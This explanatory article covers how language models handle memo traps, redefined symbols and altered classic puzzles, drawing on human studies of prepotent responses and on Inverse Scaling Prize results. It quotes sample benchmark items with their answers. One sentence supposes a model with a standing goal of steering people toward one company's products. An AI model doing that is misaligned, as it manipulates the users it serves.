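# Memorized phrases and altered classic puzzles as tests of whether language models can override a habitual answer

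## Habitual responses and the control that overrides them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from so much text that they can reproduce many proverbs, quotations and puzzles word for word. In some tests, the tester changes one of these memorized texts so that the memorized answer is wrong.

In a memo trap, the prompt asks for an unusual ending to a memorized phrase. For example, it might ask for a sentence that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavier". The task is easy, but a model that recites the proverb will write "fonder" and fail. An altered puzzle is a well-known puzzle with a detail changed so that the right answer is different. In the classic river crossing, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat with room for the farmer and one of the three, without ever leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the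 goat alone with the cabbage. This takes seven crossings. If the farmer has only a goat, it takes one crossing, and a model that still gives the seven-crossing solution has answered the original puzzle instead of the altered one.

Psychologists call a response prepotent when habit or training makes it the strongest one in a situation, whether or not it suits the task. Overriding a prepotent response means giving the response the task requires instead. Both ideas come from experiments on people, some more than eighty years old.

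### The Stroop task

John Ridley Stroop described the best-known of these experiments in 1935. People see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, the right response is "red", but people have a "strong prepotent tendency to read the word" (Miller and Cohen, 2001).

The size of the effect is well established. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) collected figures from earlier experiments in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*. People take about 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name a colour. A conflicting word adds roughly 100 milliseconds to naming the ink colour, and a matching word cuts 20 to 50. The ink colour has almost no effect on how fast people read the word. Most people still name the right colour most of the time, so the habit slows them more than it causes errors, and counting only errors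 would miss most of the effect.

Practice, rather than speed, seems to explain why reading interferes with colour naming. In 1982 the psychologists M. O. Glaser and W. R. Glaser showed the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and it still did not interfere with reading. In a 1988 experiment that Cohen and colleagues rely on heavily, Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. After a day of this, ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, while the shapes had no effect on naming the ink. Colour naming, the weak response in the Stroop task, had become the strong one. After twenty days of practice the pattern had reversed. A response is therefore prepotent only relative to some competitor, and by some amount.

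### Luchins's water jars

In the Stroop task, the habit of reading a word conflicts with an instruction to name its ink color. Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments tested a habitual method of solving problems, so they more closely resemble altered puzzles.

Luchins gave people three jars of fixed size, A, B and C, and an amount of water to measure out. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B and pour off enough to fill A once and C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The first several problems, the "set" problems, all have this solution, B − A − 2C. Then come "critical" problems, which have a shortcut as well. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, the long method works, but so does 15 + 3. An "extinction" problem has only the short solution. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the long method leaves 9 units, and the answer is 14 − 8. (These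 jars are from *Mind the Trap*, an experiment on mindfulness practice with problems adapted from Luchins's.)

Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) summarized Luchins's design as six set problems, two critical problems, an extinction problem and two more critical problems. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of answers to the first two critical problems used the long method. Almost everyone who had skipped the set problems found the short method. Luchins called the effect Einstellung, German for a mental set or attitude. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, volunteers gave up on the extinction problem and said it was impossible.

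Shulman fairly objected that persisting with the long method on the critical problems may be sensible, because someone who has just practised it can apply it in a few seconds and might well spend longer looking for a shortcut than the shortcut would save. This reasoning does not justify persisting on the extinction problem, where the practised method gives the wrong amount. An altered puzzle resembles the extinction problem more than the critical problems.

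Luchins thought that practice beyond the first set problem made no difference, but he never tested this systematically. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested it by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to solve between 0 and 40 set problems first.

| Set problems solved first | Used the short method on both early critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
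|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A habit can hide a better method without being strong enough to cause a wrong answer. After a single set problem, most people missed the shortcut, yet everyone who had solved 5 or 10 could drop the long method once it stopped working. A substantial share got stuck only after 20 or 40. Each group had only about 14 people, so the individual percentages are rough.

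Circumstances also affect whether people override a habitual method. When Luchins had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers, more than half switched to the simplest solution on the remaining problems. When he put schoolchildren under time pressure and told them the test would count toward their grades, 97% failed the extinction problem, compared with 58% without the pressure.

Trying to look for alternatives may not be enough to override a habitual answer, either. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, tracked expert chess players' eye movements and found that the first idea drew their attention toward whatever fit it, even when the players believed they were searching for another solution.

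### How a weak response can win

Cohen and colleagues used a small simulated neural network to explain how people can name a word's ink colour even though reading is so much stronger than colour naming.

The network has two pathways, one starting from units that stand for ink colours and the other from units that stand for words. Each passes through a layer of intermediate units and ends at the same two response units, "red" and "green". Cohen and colleagues trained the network on reading ten times as often as on colour naming, without ever showing it a word and a colour together. Training strengthened the connections in both pathways, but more so in the word pathway.

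On top of this there are two task units, one for "name the colour" and one for "read the word". They carry no information about the answer. All they do is make one pathway more responsive. Each intermediate unit adds up its input, x, and converts the total into an activation between 0 and 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This S-shaped curve is steepest at x = 0 and nearly flat far from it. Every intermediate unit has a built-in bias of about −4, which puts it on the flat part, where input makes little difference. An active task unit adds 4 to each intermediate unit in its own pathway, which cancels the bias and lets those units respond strongly to input.

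When the word GREEN appears in red ink and "name the colour" is switched on, the colour pathway has no handicap, so the ink's contribution of 2.20 raises the unit for red from 0.5 to 0.90. The word pathway is still handicapped by 4, so the word's contribution of 2.63 gives a total of 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and an activation of 0.20. Strong connections further along the word pathway amplify this small activation. The network still responds "red", but it takes longer to accumulate enough evidence for "red" over "green" to reach a threshold. When the task is reading, the unattended colour produces a weaker activation (0.14 at the same stage) and then passes through weaker connections, so it hardly affects the response.

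In this model, a task signal overrides a habit by supporting the weaker response, while the habit stays active and continues to influence what the person does. Researchers have since relabelled the model to fit a wide range of other phenomena, according to LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*.

Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, criticize models of this kind for reproducing the Stroop effect by adjusting the strengths of pathways without explaining why interference occurs. In their own network, interference is a side effect of tuning for speed. Giving the word more influence makes the network faster overall but more error-prone when word and colour conflict.

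Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a second gap. The model starts with the task unit already on, so it does not explain the process that takes a person from hearing an instruction to having the right task signal active.

### Knowing a rule and not acting on it

That process can fail on its own. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) studied what they named goal neglect, in which people disregard a task requirement they have understood. In their best-known task, people read out letters from one of two columns, and a plus or minus sign tells them which column to read next. Some people carry on as if the sign had not appeared, even though they can correctly explain what it means.

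Duncan (1995), in *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes*, describes such neglect as characteristic of patients with frontal lobe damage and links it to situations that are new or offer only weak cues about what to do. Duncan and colleagues also link it to general intelligence, which they think largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobe.

Goal neglect is a reason for caution when interpreting tests of language models. A model may restate an instruction correctly and still not follow it, so a familiar answer does not show that the model failed to represent the instruction.

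### The same competition in a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Absence makes the heart grow", the model puts nearly all of the probability on "fonder". The prior is this preference for certain continuations, which the model learns in training and has before it takes the particular instruction into account.

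Instruction tuning teaches a text-predicting model to do what prompts ask. Without it, a model may continue the text of an instruction instead of following it. Developers also train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the final answer depends on those steps as well as on the prompt.

Psychological terms need some care when applied to language models. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) include inhibition among the abilities they want to measure in AI systems and compare with human performance. But they define abilities by what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. Researchers have given language models the Stroop task, but a Stroop-like score would not show that a model contains anything like a task unit.

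What a language model does offer is a direct measure of the competition. Its margin is the log-probability of the required answer minus the log-probability of the familiar one. The margin is positive when the model prefers the required answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A simple guess about where the margin comes from is:

margin = push from the instruction − pull of the prior

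Suppose the prior favours "fonder" over "heavier" by 4 nats, or about 55 to 1. With no instruction, and ignoring all other words, "heavier" would come up about 2% of the time. An instruction that adds 3 nats in favour of "heavier" gives a margin of −1, so the probability of "heavier" is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. An instruction that adds 5 nats gives a margin of +1 and a probability of 73%.

Most tests count the 27% case as a failure, even though the instruction multiplied the odds of the right answer by 20, because the phrase's pull was stronger still. With a proverb whose pull was only 2 nats, the same instruction would have made the right answer the more probable one. Many testers always take the most probable answer, and this item then scores 0% with one instruction and 100% with the other. That makes a difference of 2 nats look like the difference between ignoring instructions and obeying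 them.

The formula assumes that the instruction is worth the same number of nats whatever phrase it competes with, and this assumption could be wrong. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the task signal changes how responsive each pathway is rather than adding a fixed amount to one side. A researcher can compare the two accounts by keeping the instruction constant, varying how familiar the phrase is, and measuring whether each extra nat of prior reduces the margin by exactly one nat.

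### Prompted and standing goals

In a memo trap, the push comes from a prompted goal, which is a goal stated in the text the model is currently reading, including any instructions a developer has placed before the user's message. A standing goal is one the model would bring to a conversation even if the text didn't state it. If a model steered people toward one company's products across many conversations without being asked to in the text, a standing goal would be one possible explanation.

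Deleting the instruction from a memo trap removes the prompted goal. A standing goal would survive the deletion, but so does the prior, because both come from training. A preference that remains without the instruction could therefore be a goal or a habit, and the margin on one prompt is not enough to tell which.

Altered puzzles are a less clear case of overriding a habit than memo traps. The prompt describes a farmer, a goat and a boat and asks how to get across the river, but it seldom includes an instruction to answer this version rather than the famous one. A model that answers "one crossing" has used the details in the prompt, and it may also have applied a general aim of answering the question as asked, which the prompt doesn't mention.

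## Famous phrases and redefined symbols as tests

The best-known memo traps came out of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that ran from June to October 2022. Language models usually get better at a task as they grow or receive more training. The organizers were looking for tasks that show inverse scaling, where performance gets worse instead.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. None won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, largely because they did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world.

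Contestants had to supply at least 300 examples and show results on GPT-3, a series of OpenAI models from 2020. The organizers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which contestants could not have tuned their examples to. But contestants looked for failures and the organizers rewarded the clearest ones, so results on the winning tasks don't measure how often a model follows habit instead of an ordinary instruction.

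The organizers also had to check that the labels were correct. Switching all the labels on an easy true-or-false quiz, for example, would make better models score worse, which would look like inverse scaling. Crowd workers therefore answered a random sample of at least 50 items from each task, and on all four tasks described below they agreed with 100% of the labels. Because they could look things up online, their agreement shows which answers people consider correct, but not how hard people find it to suppress the familiar answer. In the Stroop task, that difficulty shows up mostly as a delay.

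### Three tasks with a strong prior

McKenzie and colleagues explain some of the winning tasks by what they call a strong prior. A model draws on both the prompt and what training has stored in its weights (the numbers that determine its output). These normally agree, but a tester can write a prompt that contradicts the training text. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in training.

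Memo Trap, by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu, has 936 items. One prompt is:

*Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow*

The answer options are " heavy." and " fonder.", and " heavy." is correct. Another item begins "Actions speak louder than" and requires "thoughts" instead of "words". Part of the task also draws on Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South, so a model that recites them produces racist text.

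Redefine, by Xudong Shen, has 1,244 items. Each prompt gives a known symbol or word a new meaning and includes a question that depends on that meaning. One prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must choose its first digit from "4", which is correct, and "3". For the second round, Shen added ordinary words with their meanings reversed.

Resisting Correction, by Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman, is the largest of these tests, with 7,344 items. The model has to repeat a sentence exactly. The prompt shows a couple of sentences copied exactly, then gives a new one containing an error, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The copy stops just before the misspelled word, and the options are " prios", which is correct, and " priors". A model can get this item wrong without having memorized the sentence, because the item tests the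 general habit of spelling words correctly. Other items use famous quotations with one word changed.

The strong-prior explanation is a hypothesis, and the organizers have not always classified these tasks the same way. Their earlier announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, used Redefine to illustrate another suspected cause, in which a hard task contains an easier, misleading one. Both explanations fit Redefine, since answering a question about the ordinary π is easier than answering one about a redefined π.

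### A habit that the prompt sets up

In Pattern Match Suppression, by Tomasz Korbak, the familiar answer comes from a pattern in the prompt. One prompt asks for six symbols "alternating between two symbols (A B) but ending unexpectedly" and supplies the first five, "A, B, A, B, A". The options are "A", which breaks the pattern and is correct, and "B", which continues it. The 1,428 items use two-symbol patterns of various lengths.

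A model generally tends to continue patterns, which is useful for predicting text. But the particular answer it has to suppress in this task comes only from the five symbols it has just read, so memorizing less text would not help. McKenzie and colleagues therefore group this task with those that contain a misleading easier task, rather than with those involving strong priors.

They also admit that "unexpectedly" is vague, since a "C" or a question mark would be at least as unexpected as a second "A". The crowd workers had no trouble working out what the prompt meant, but they could see that "A" and "B" were the only choices, and a model that only continues the text isn't given that list.

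### How the scoring works

In all four tasks the model doesn't write an answer. A program reads off the probability that the model gives to each option and rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

score = P(required) / (P(required) + P(familiar))

Leaving the full stops aside for now, suppose a model gives " heavy" a probability of 0.02 and " fonder" a probability of 0.60. The score is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 0.03. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score, about 3.4 here, and the tester averages it over all the items.

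This loss is the margin in another form:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

In the example, the margin is ln(0.02 / 0.60), or −3.4. The loss is almost exactly the negative of the margin when a model gives the familiar answer a much higher probability than the required one, and it is close to zero when the required answer is much more probable.

The rescaling discards the 38% of probability that the model gave to all other continuations. A model that gives " heavy" 0.002 and " fonder" 0.001 gets the item right, with a score of 0.67, although it would almost always write something else. The score measures only the model's preference between two answers, so it can be a poor guide to what the model would write.

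Accuracy is the share of items on which the model prefers the required answer. A model that can't make sense of the prompt should have no consistent preference and land near 50%, with a loss of about 0.69 per item if it splits its probability evenly. An accuracy well below 50% means the model consistently favours the familiar answer, which it can do only if it knows the phrase. With 936 items, random guessing would produce an accuracy of 45% or lower only about one time in a thousand.

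However, a model can also score below 50% because of a general bias towards one answer. In another prize-winning task, about a form of logical inference, the right answer to every item is "Yes", so a model biased towards "No" gets almost everything wrong. Memo Trap doesn't have this problem, because its two options change from item to item.

An accuracy above 50% is also hard to interpret, because a small model that tends to repeat recent words might favour "heavy" just because it appears in the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues similarly suggest that the smallest models may do better on Pattern Match Suppression because they don't pick up the pattern. If so, larger models' apparent decline in following instructions is partly due to their getting fewer answers right by luck.

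McKenzie and colleagues point out another weakness of Memo Trap. A model might prefer the memorized word as part of a longer sentence that follows the instruction, such as "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the silence heavy," but that preference would still count as an error. They suggest adding a full stop to the options, although the options they print already have one.

The full stop reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.60 but would end the sentence there only 10% of the time. The probability of " fonder." is then 0.06. If "heavy" has a probability of 0.02 and a full stop follows it 90% of the time, " heavy." has 0.018. The model still gets the item wrong, even though it would usually have continued past "fonder". Having the model finish the sentence and checking its last word would avoid this problem.

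### Results up to GPT-4

On Memo Trap, most series of models got steadily worse as they got larger. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both still fell from above 50% with their smallest model to below 50% with their largest. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, also scored below 50%, lower than every GPT-3 model. An early version of GPT-4 with further training on human feedback scored below 50% as well. The organizers obtained the GPT-4 results privately and had no other details about either version.

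The Redefine results were noisier. In every series, the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the series started above 50%, and more than half ended at or below it, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and PaLM, the two with the largest models.

On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the odd word, while larger ones more often corrected it. Accuracy showed signs of recovering at larger sizes in four model series, but only Chinchilla's largest model beat its smallest. These results are from models from 2023 and earlier, and in later tests some of the downward trends reversed.

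On Resisting Correction, the decline with size was steeper in two series of instruction-tuned models. One consisted of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further on model-written text that people rated highly. The other consisted of models that Anthropic had trained to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences. People who rate chatbot answers probably like to see typos fixed, so this training may have strengthened the habit that the task penalizes. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic's models because the prompts weren't written as conversations, the format those models were meant to receive.

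Tuning may have helped on Pattern Match Suppression. Among the larger models, only the tuned GPT-3 models and the two versions of GPT-4 got any items right.

The organizers also tested Anthropic's untuned models at 15 points during training. On Memo Trap and Redefine, small models tended to keep improving as they trained on more text, while large ones improved and then got worse. One would expect this if a model first learns to use its prompt and then keeps learning the familiar answers more thoroughly.

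These declines could occur even if instructions had more effect on larger models. In the formula from the previous section, the margin is the push from the instruction minus the pull of the prior. Suppose a small model has a push of 1 nat and a pull of 0.5, and a large model has a push of 3 and a pull of 5. The margin falls from +0.5 to −2, and the score from 0.62 to 0.12, although the instruction has three times as much effect on the large model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on the prompt, but the scores would look the same if larger models relied on it more and the pull of the memorized proverbs had grown by even more. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester would also have to measure the preference for "fonder" without the instruction.

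### Swapped names in code

Redefinition also occurs in programming, where a line of code can legitimately change what a name means. In Python, *len* gives the length of something and *print* displays it on the screen. The line *len, print = print, len* swaps the two names. After that, a programmer who wants to display the length of x has to write *len(print(x))* instead of the usual *print(len(x))*.

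Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, using 1,000 functions from public GitHub code. Before each function, they added a line that swaps two of Python's built-in names. They then compared the probability a model assigned to the function's original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it assigned to a version that used the swapped names correctly.

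Every model preferred the original code, which was wrong here, every time. Accuracy was therefore zero for all of them, and only the loss could show a trend. The loss rose with size in the GPT-3 and OPT series, which means larger models preferred the wrong code more strongly. It was mostly flat in CodeGen, a series that Salesforce trained for programming.

A zero on this test is less striking than a zero on Memo Trap would be. A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gap between the correct and original versions can grow with length. If a function uses the swapped names four times, and each use lowers the correct version's log-probability by 2 nats relative to the original, the total gap is 8 nats. The model would have to raise the probability of each swapped name much more before its accuracy rose above zero.

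Chat models didn't supply the probabilities this method needs, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time. Two of Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. The experiment did not include any programmers, so there is no human figure for comparison.

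### Old meanings and unfamiliar rules

A model could fail these code tests because the old meanings bias it towards the wrong answer, or because it has trouble applying any unfamiliar rules. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that helps separate these two causes.

They gave models programs in a small language resembling C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the values of the variables at the end. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols trade meanings: + subtracts, − adds, < means "greater than". In another version, the operations have symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly ever appears in the text that models learn from. A model has to consult the rules in both cases, but only the traded symbols have a well-known meaning to override. (Wang (2026), in *Persistent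 Priors, Preserved Targets*, makes a comparison of this kind for single words, by defining either "doctor" or a neutral word as "forest".)

The table gives the percentage of programs for which four reasoning models got the final values right. People adapted these short programs from coding exercises.

| Model | Usual symbols | New symbols | Traded symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
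| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, lost 12 points when it had to use new symbols and 91 points when the old symbols traded meanings. Unfamiliar rules therefore explain only a small part of its failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing, so not every 2025 model had this weakness.

Misreading the rules doesn't seem to be the cause either. In a separate multiple-choice test, most of the models matched each formal rule to its plain-English description almost perfectly, including the rules with swapped meanings. This resembles goal neglect, in which people understand a rule but don't act on it.

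A single percentage can't show how well a model overrides old meanings, because the result also depends on how the rules are written. The table covers rules that break a calculation into very small steps. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same swapped meanings in a notation with larger steps, QwQ rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini fell from 63% to 41%.

The difficulty of working with unfamiliar symbols matters more in longer programs. On computer-generated programs of around 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right with the usual symbols, 47% with new ones and 39% with traded ones. Most of the drop therefore occurs even with new symbols, which have no old meaning to override. Some of it may be an artefact, because models split each rare symbol into several tokens, which roughly doubled the length of these programs.

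Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, fixed this by choosing new symbols that take one token each. They also made the answer much simpler, since the model only has to decide whether a program will run or stop with an error and, if there is an error, which rule it breaks. Trading symbols changes what counts as an error. When `*` and `/` trade meanings, `5 * 0` is a division by zero and `5 / 0` is a valid multiplication. The open coding models they tested still did especially badly when the rules changed, so the need to produce a long calculation can't fully explain the failures. The models did badly with new symbols as well as traded ones, so the symbols' old meanings can't fully explain the failures either.

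### Definitions that a model might have reason to reject

The meaning of + in a made-up programming language is entirely up to whoever writes the rules. Other redefinitions leave more room for argument.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended the idea behind Redefine to 15 mathematical and physical constants and a range of units. They varied how strange the new value was, for example by setting π to 4.5, 500 or −10, or to the value of another constant. Larger models used the memorized values more often than smaller ones and were less likely to decline to answer. Changing the style of the prompt affected how often models used the memorized values but did not eliminate the behavior.

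The questions also vary in difficulty, and some of the harder ones are debatable. "What is π multiplied by 3?" has a clear answer, which is 13.5 if π is 4.5. The question about the Earth's surface area is less clear. The usual formula, 4πr², gives about 510 million square kilometres with the real π, about 730 million with a π of 4.5, and a negative area with a π of −10. Redefining a symbol doesn't change the size of the planet, so 510 million is a defensible answer, even though a model that gives it has ignored the redefinition in its calculation.

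Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) found something similar with circuits. For *When Models Ignore Definitions*, they wrote 30 short problems in digital logic, some of which redefine a standard operation, and tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On the redefinition problems, the first two got 85.7% right and Gemini got 71.4%. Those percentages fit only seven problems, with one error each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini, so the differences between the models mean very little. The breakdown of errors by type also doesn't add up to 100% for two of the models.

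The individual answers are more useful than the percentages. One problem defines AB as A + B ("A or B") instead of the usual "A and B". The task is to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, this is A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. Under the ordinary definition, it simplifies to B, which is the answer both ChatGPT and Gemini gave.

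Claude's error came on a problem about a NAND gate, a circuit component that normally outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The problem defines the gate as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected this definition and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues count this as the same kind of error as answering B, provided the scoring requires models to follow the prompt's definition. But Claude had evidently detected the new definition, since it argued against it. Training that rewards correcting people's mistakes could produce this answer, and more practice at suppressing familiar responses would not necessarily change it.

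## How classic puzzles are altered, and the right answers

In a memo trap, the instruction specifies the word the model has to use, which makes it clear that the usual ending would be wrong. The redefinition tasks also state the new meaning of π or + explicitly. The prompt for an altered puzzle, however, usually just asks for the answer, without mentioning that a famous version exists or that its solution no longer works.

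In *The Riddle Riddle*, for example, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave language models altered riddles and asked only for "one definitive answer" to each and a one-sentence explanation. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) did write a prompt that forbids "memorized solutions", but they tested it separately, as a possible remedy. Even that prompt is less explicit than a memo trap, because it doesn't specify which answer to avoid.

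A model has to notice the change and then work out the new answer, and it can fail at either step. Altered puzzles are closer to ordinary use than memo traps, because people whose question resembles a famous one rarely warn the model about the resemblance.

### Two collections from 2024

cpldcpu's *Misguided Attention* (2024) is a public collection of altered puzzles on the code-sharing site GitHub. The username belongs to the person who started it in May 2024. Other people contributed many of the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested two. By 2025 the collection had more than 50, most of them slight variations on well-known riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. The model is supposed to solve each problem as stated. cpldcpu compares the typical mistake to Einstellung, the effect Luchins found when people kept using a practised method on his water-jar problems.

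The collection works better as a source of prompts than as a finished test, because many entries have a short comment instead of a solution. For several riddles, the comment only rules out the familiar answer. For example, the answer to the classic riddle about what is tall when young and short when old is a candle. The altered version changes "short when old" to "taller when old", and its comment is "Definitely not a candle". A tree and a giraffe would both fit.

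In the same month, Williams and Huckle (2024) published a smaller set of 30 questions in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*. Twelve are puzzles that resemble popular ones online but differ in a critical way that makes them much easier. The rest test such things as counting, spatial reasoning and popular science. Williams and Huckle included a question only if they judged it easy for an average adult and at least one of the models they tested got it wrong. Because of this selection, as with the Inverse Scaling Prize, low scores on the set don't show how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

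Williams and Huckle found one of their questions, a version of the Monty Hall problem, by asking GPT-4 Turbo for puzzles it might get wrong. They marked the models' answers by hand, from 0 to 100%, and gave only 60% for a correct answer with incorrect reasoning. Marking the reasoning as well as the answer is useful for altered puzzles, because many have a yes-or-no answer that a model can easily get right by accident.

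Later researchers paired each altered puzzle with its original to check whether a model knew the familiar answer. Fascendini and colleagues made 30 pairs. Malek, Ge and colleagues made 97 in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variations on 25 puzzles. Some of those 25 are riddles that ChatGPT generated and people then edited. A model may never have seen them, in which case a wrong answer to a variation can't come from memory of the original.

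### Kinds of alteration

The most common alteration removes the difficulty. Malek and colleagues, who call the result an "unpuzzle", tried to change as little of the text as possible. One of their original puzzles is set on an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons could end up the same colour.

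The chameleons could not all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons had one colour, the counts for the other two colours would both be zero. But the differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and none is a multiple of 3, so no two counts can ever become equal.

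The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow chameleons can now all pair off, so after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. This changes the right answer from the familiar "no" to "yes", and only the number of purple chameleons in the prompt rules out "no".

For 64 of their unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a version with the same logic in a different setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third. If a model solves this version but fails the one with chameleons, the failure probably comes from the resemblance to the famous puzzle rather than from the reasoning. Thimmaiah and colleagues used unfamiliar symbols in their programs for the same purpose.

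Other alterations reverse which outcome the solver should prefer. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In cpldcpu's version, the five people are already dead. The usual argument for pulling the lever is that it saves more people than it kills, but here it would kill one person and save nobody, so the right answer is not to pull it.

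A puzzle can also become impossible. In the classic bridge puzzle, four people who take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a bridge at night share one torch. The bridge holds two people at a time, and a pair walks at the slower person's pace. They can all get across in 17 minutes:

- the two fastest people cross (2 minutes)
- the fastest brings the torch back (1 minute)
- the two slowest cross (10 minutes)
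- the second-fastest brings the torch back (2 minutes)
- the two fastest cross again (2 minutes)

cpldcpu slows the second person from 2 minutes to 3 and keeps the 17-minute limit. The same plan now takes 3 + 1 + 10 + 3 + 3 = 20 minutes, and no other plan is faster. The right answer is that they can't do it, but the prompt still asks how they can, which may itself push a model towards inventing a solution. In an easy version from the same collection, the bridge holds all four people, so they cross together in 10 minutes.

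The classic jug puzzle has been altered in similar ways. The original asks for exactly 4 gallons from a 3-gallon and a 5-gallon jug, which takes several rounds of filling and pouring. Williams and Huckle add a 4-gallon jug, so the answer is to fill that one. cpldcpu asks for 4 litres from a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug. If both start empty, filling, emptying and pouring between them can only leave 0, 6 or 12 litres in a jug, so measuring 4 litres is impossible.

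Riddles need a different treatment because they usually depend on a trick. Fascendini and colleagues took riddles from the internet and changed a few words so that the trick was no longer necessary. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the right answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday. In another original, six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. The altered version has only five people, so one egg is left over.

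The familiar answer can still be valid when the altered puzzle no longer needs a trick. For example, a horse called Sunday could also leave town on a Monday, so the horse's name remains a possible answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but for their main results they also accepted other logically valid answers, including the horse's name.

A riddle about three doors needed more than one change. In the original, the doors lead to a room on fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten for three years. The lion's door is the safest because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the lion has gone hungry for only three days, so it can no longer be assumed dead, and the first door leads to an empty room, which is clearly the safest choice.

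The remaining kind of alteration keeps the reasoning but changes the numbers or constraints, and so the answer. In a well-known trick question, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. In cpldcpu's version, 50 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. That is 250 machine-minutes for 5 widgets, or 50 per widget, so 100 machines need 50 minutes to make 100 widgets.

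A model that answers "5 minutes" to this question has probably recalled the original, while most other wrong answers would suggest a mistake in the calculation. Another question that helps tell these errors apart describes a pond in which the number of lotus flowers grows by two a day, from 2 on day 1 until the pond is full on day 40. The pond is half full on day 20. In the famous version the flowers double every day, so the pond is half full the day before it is full, and a model repeating that reasoning would answer day 39.

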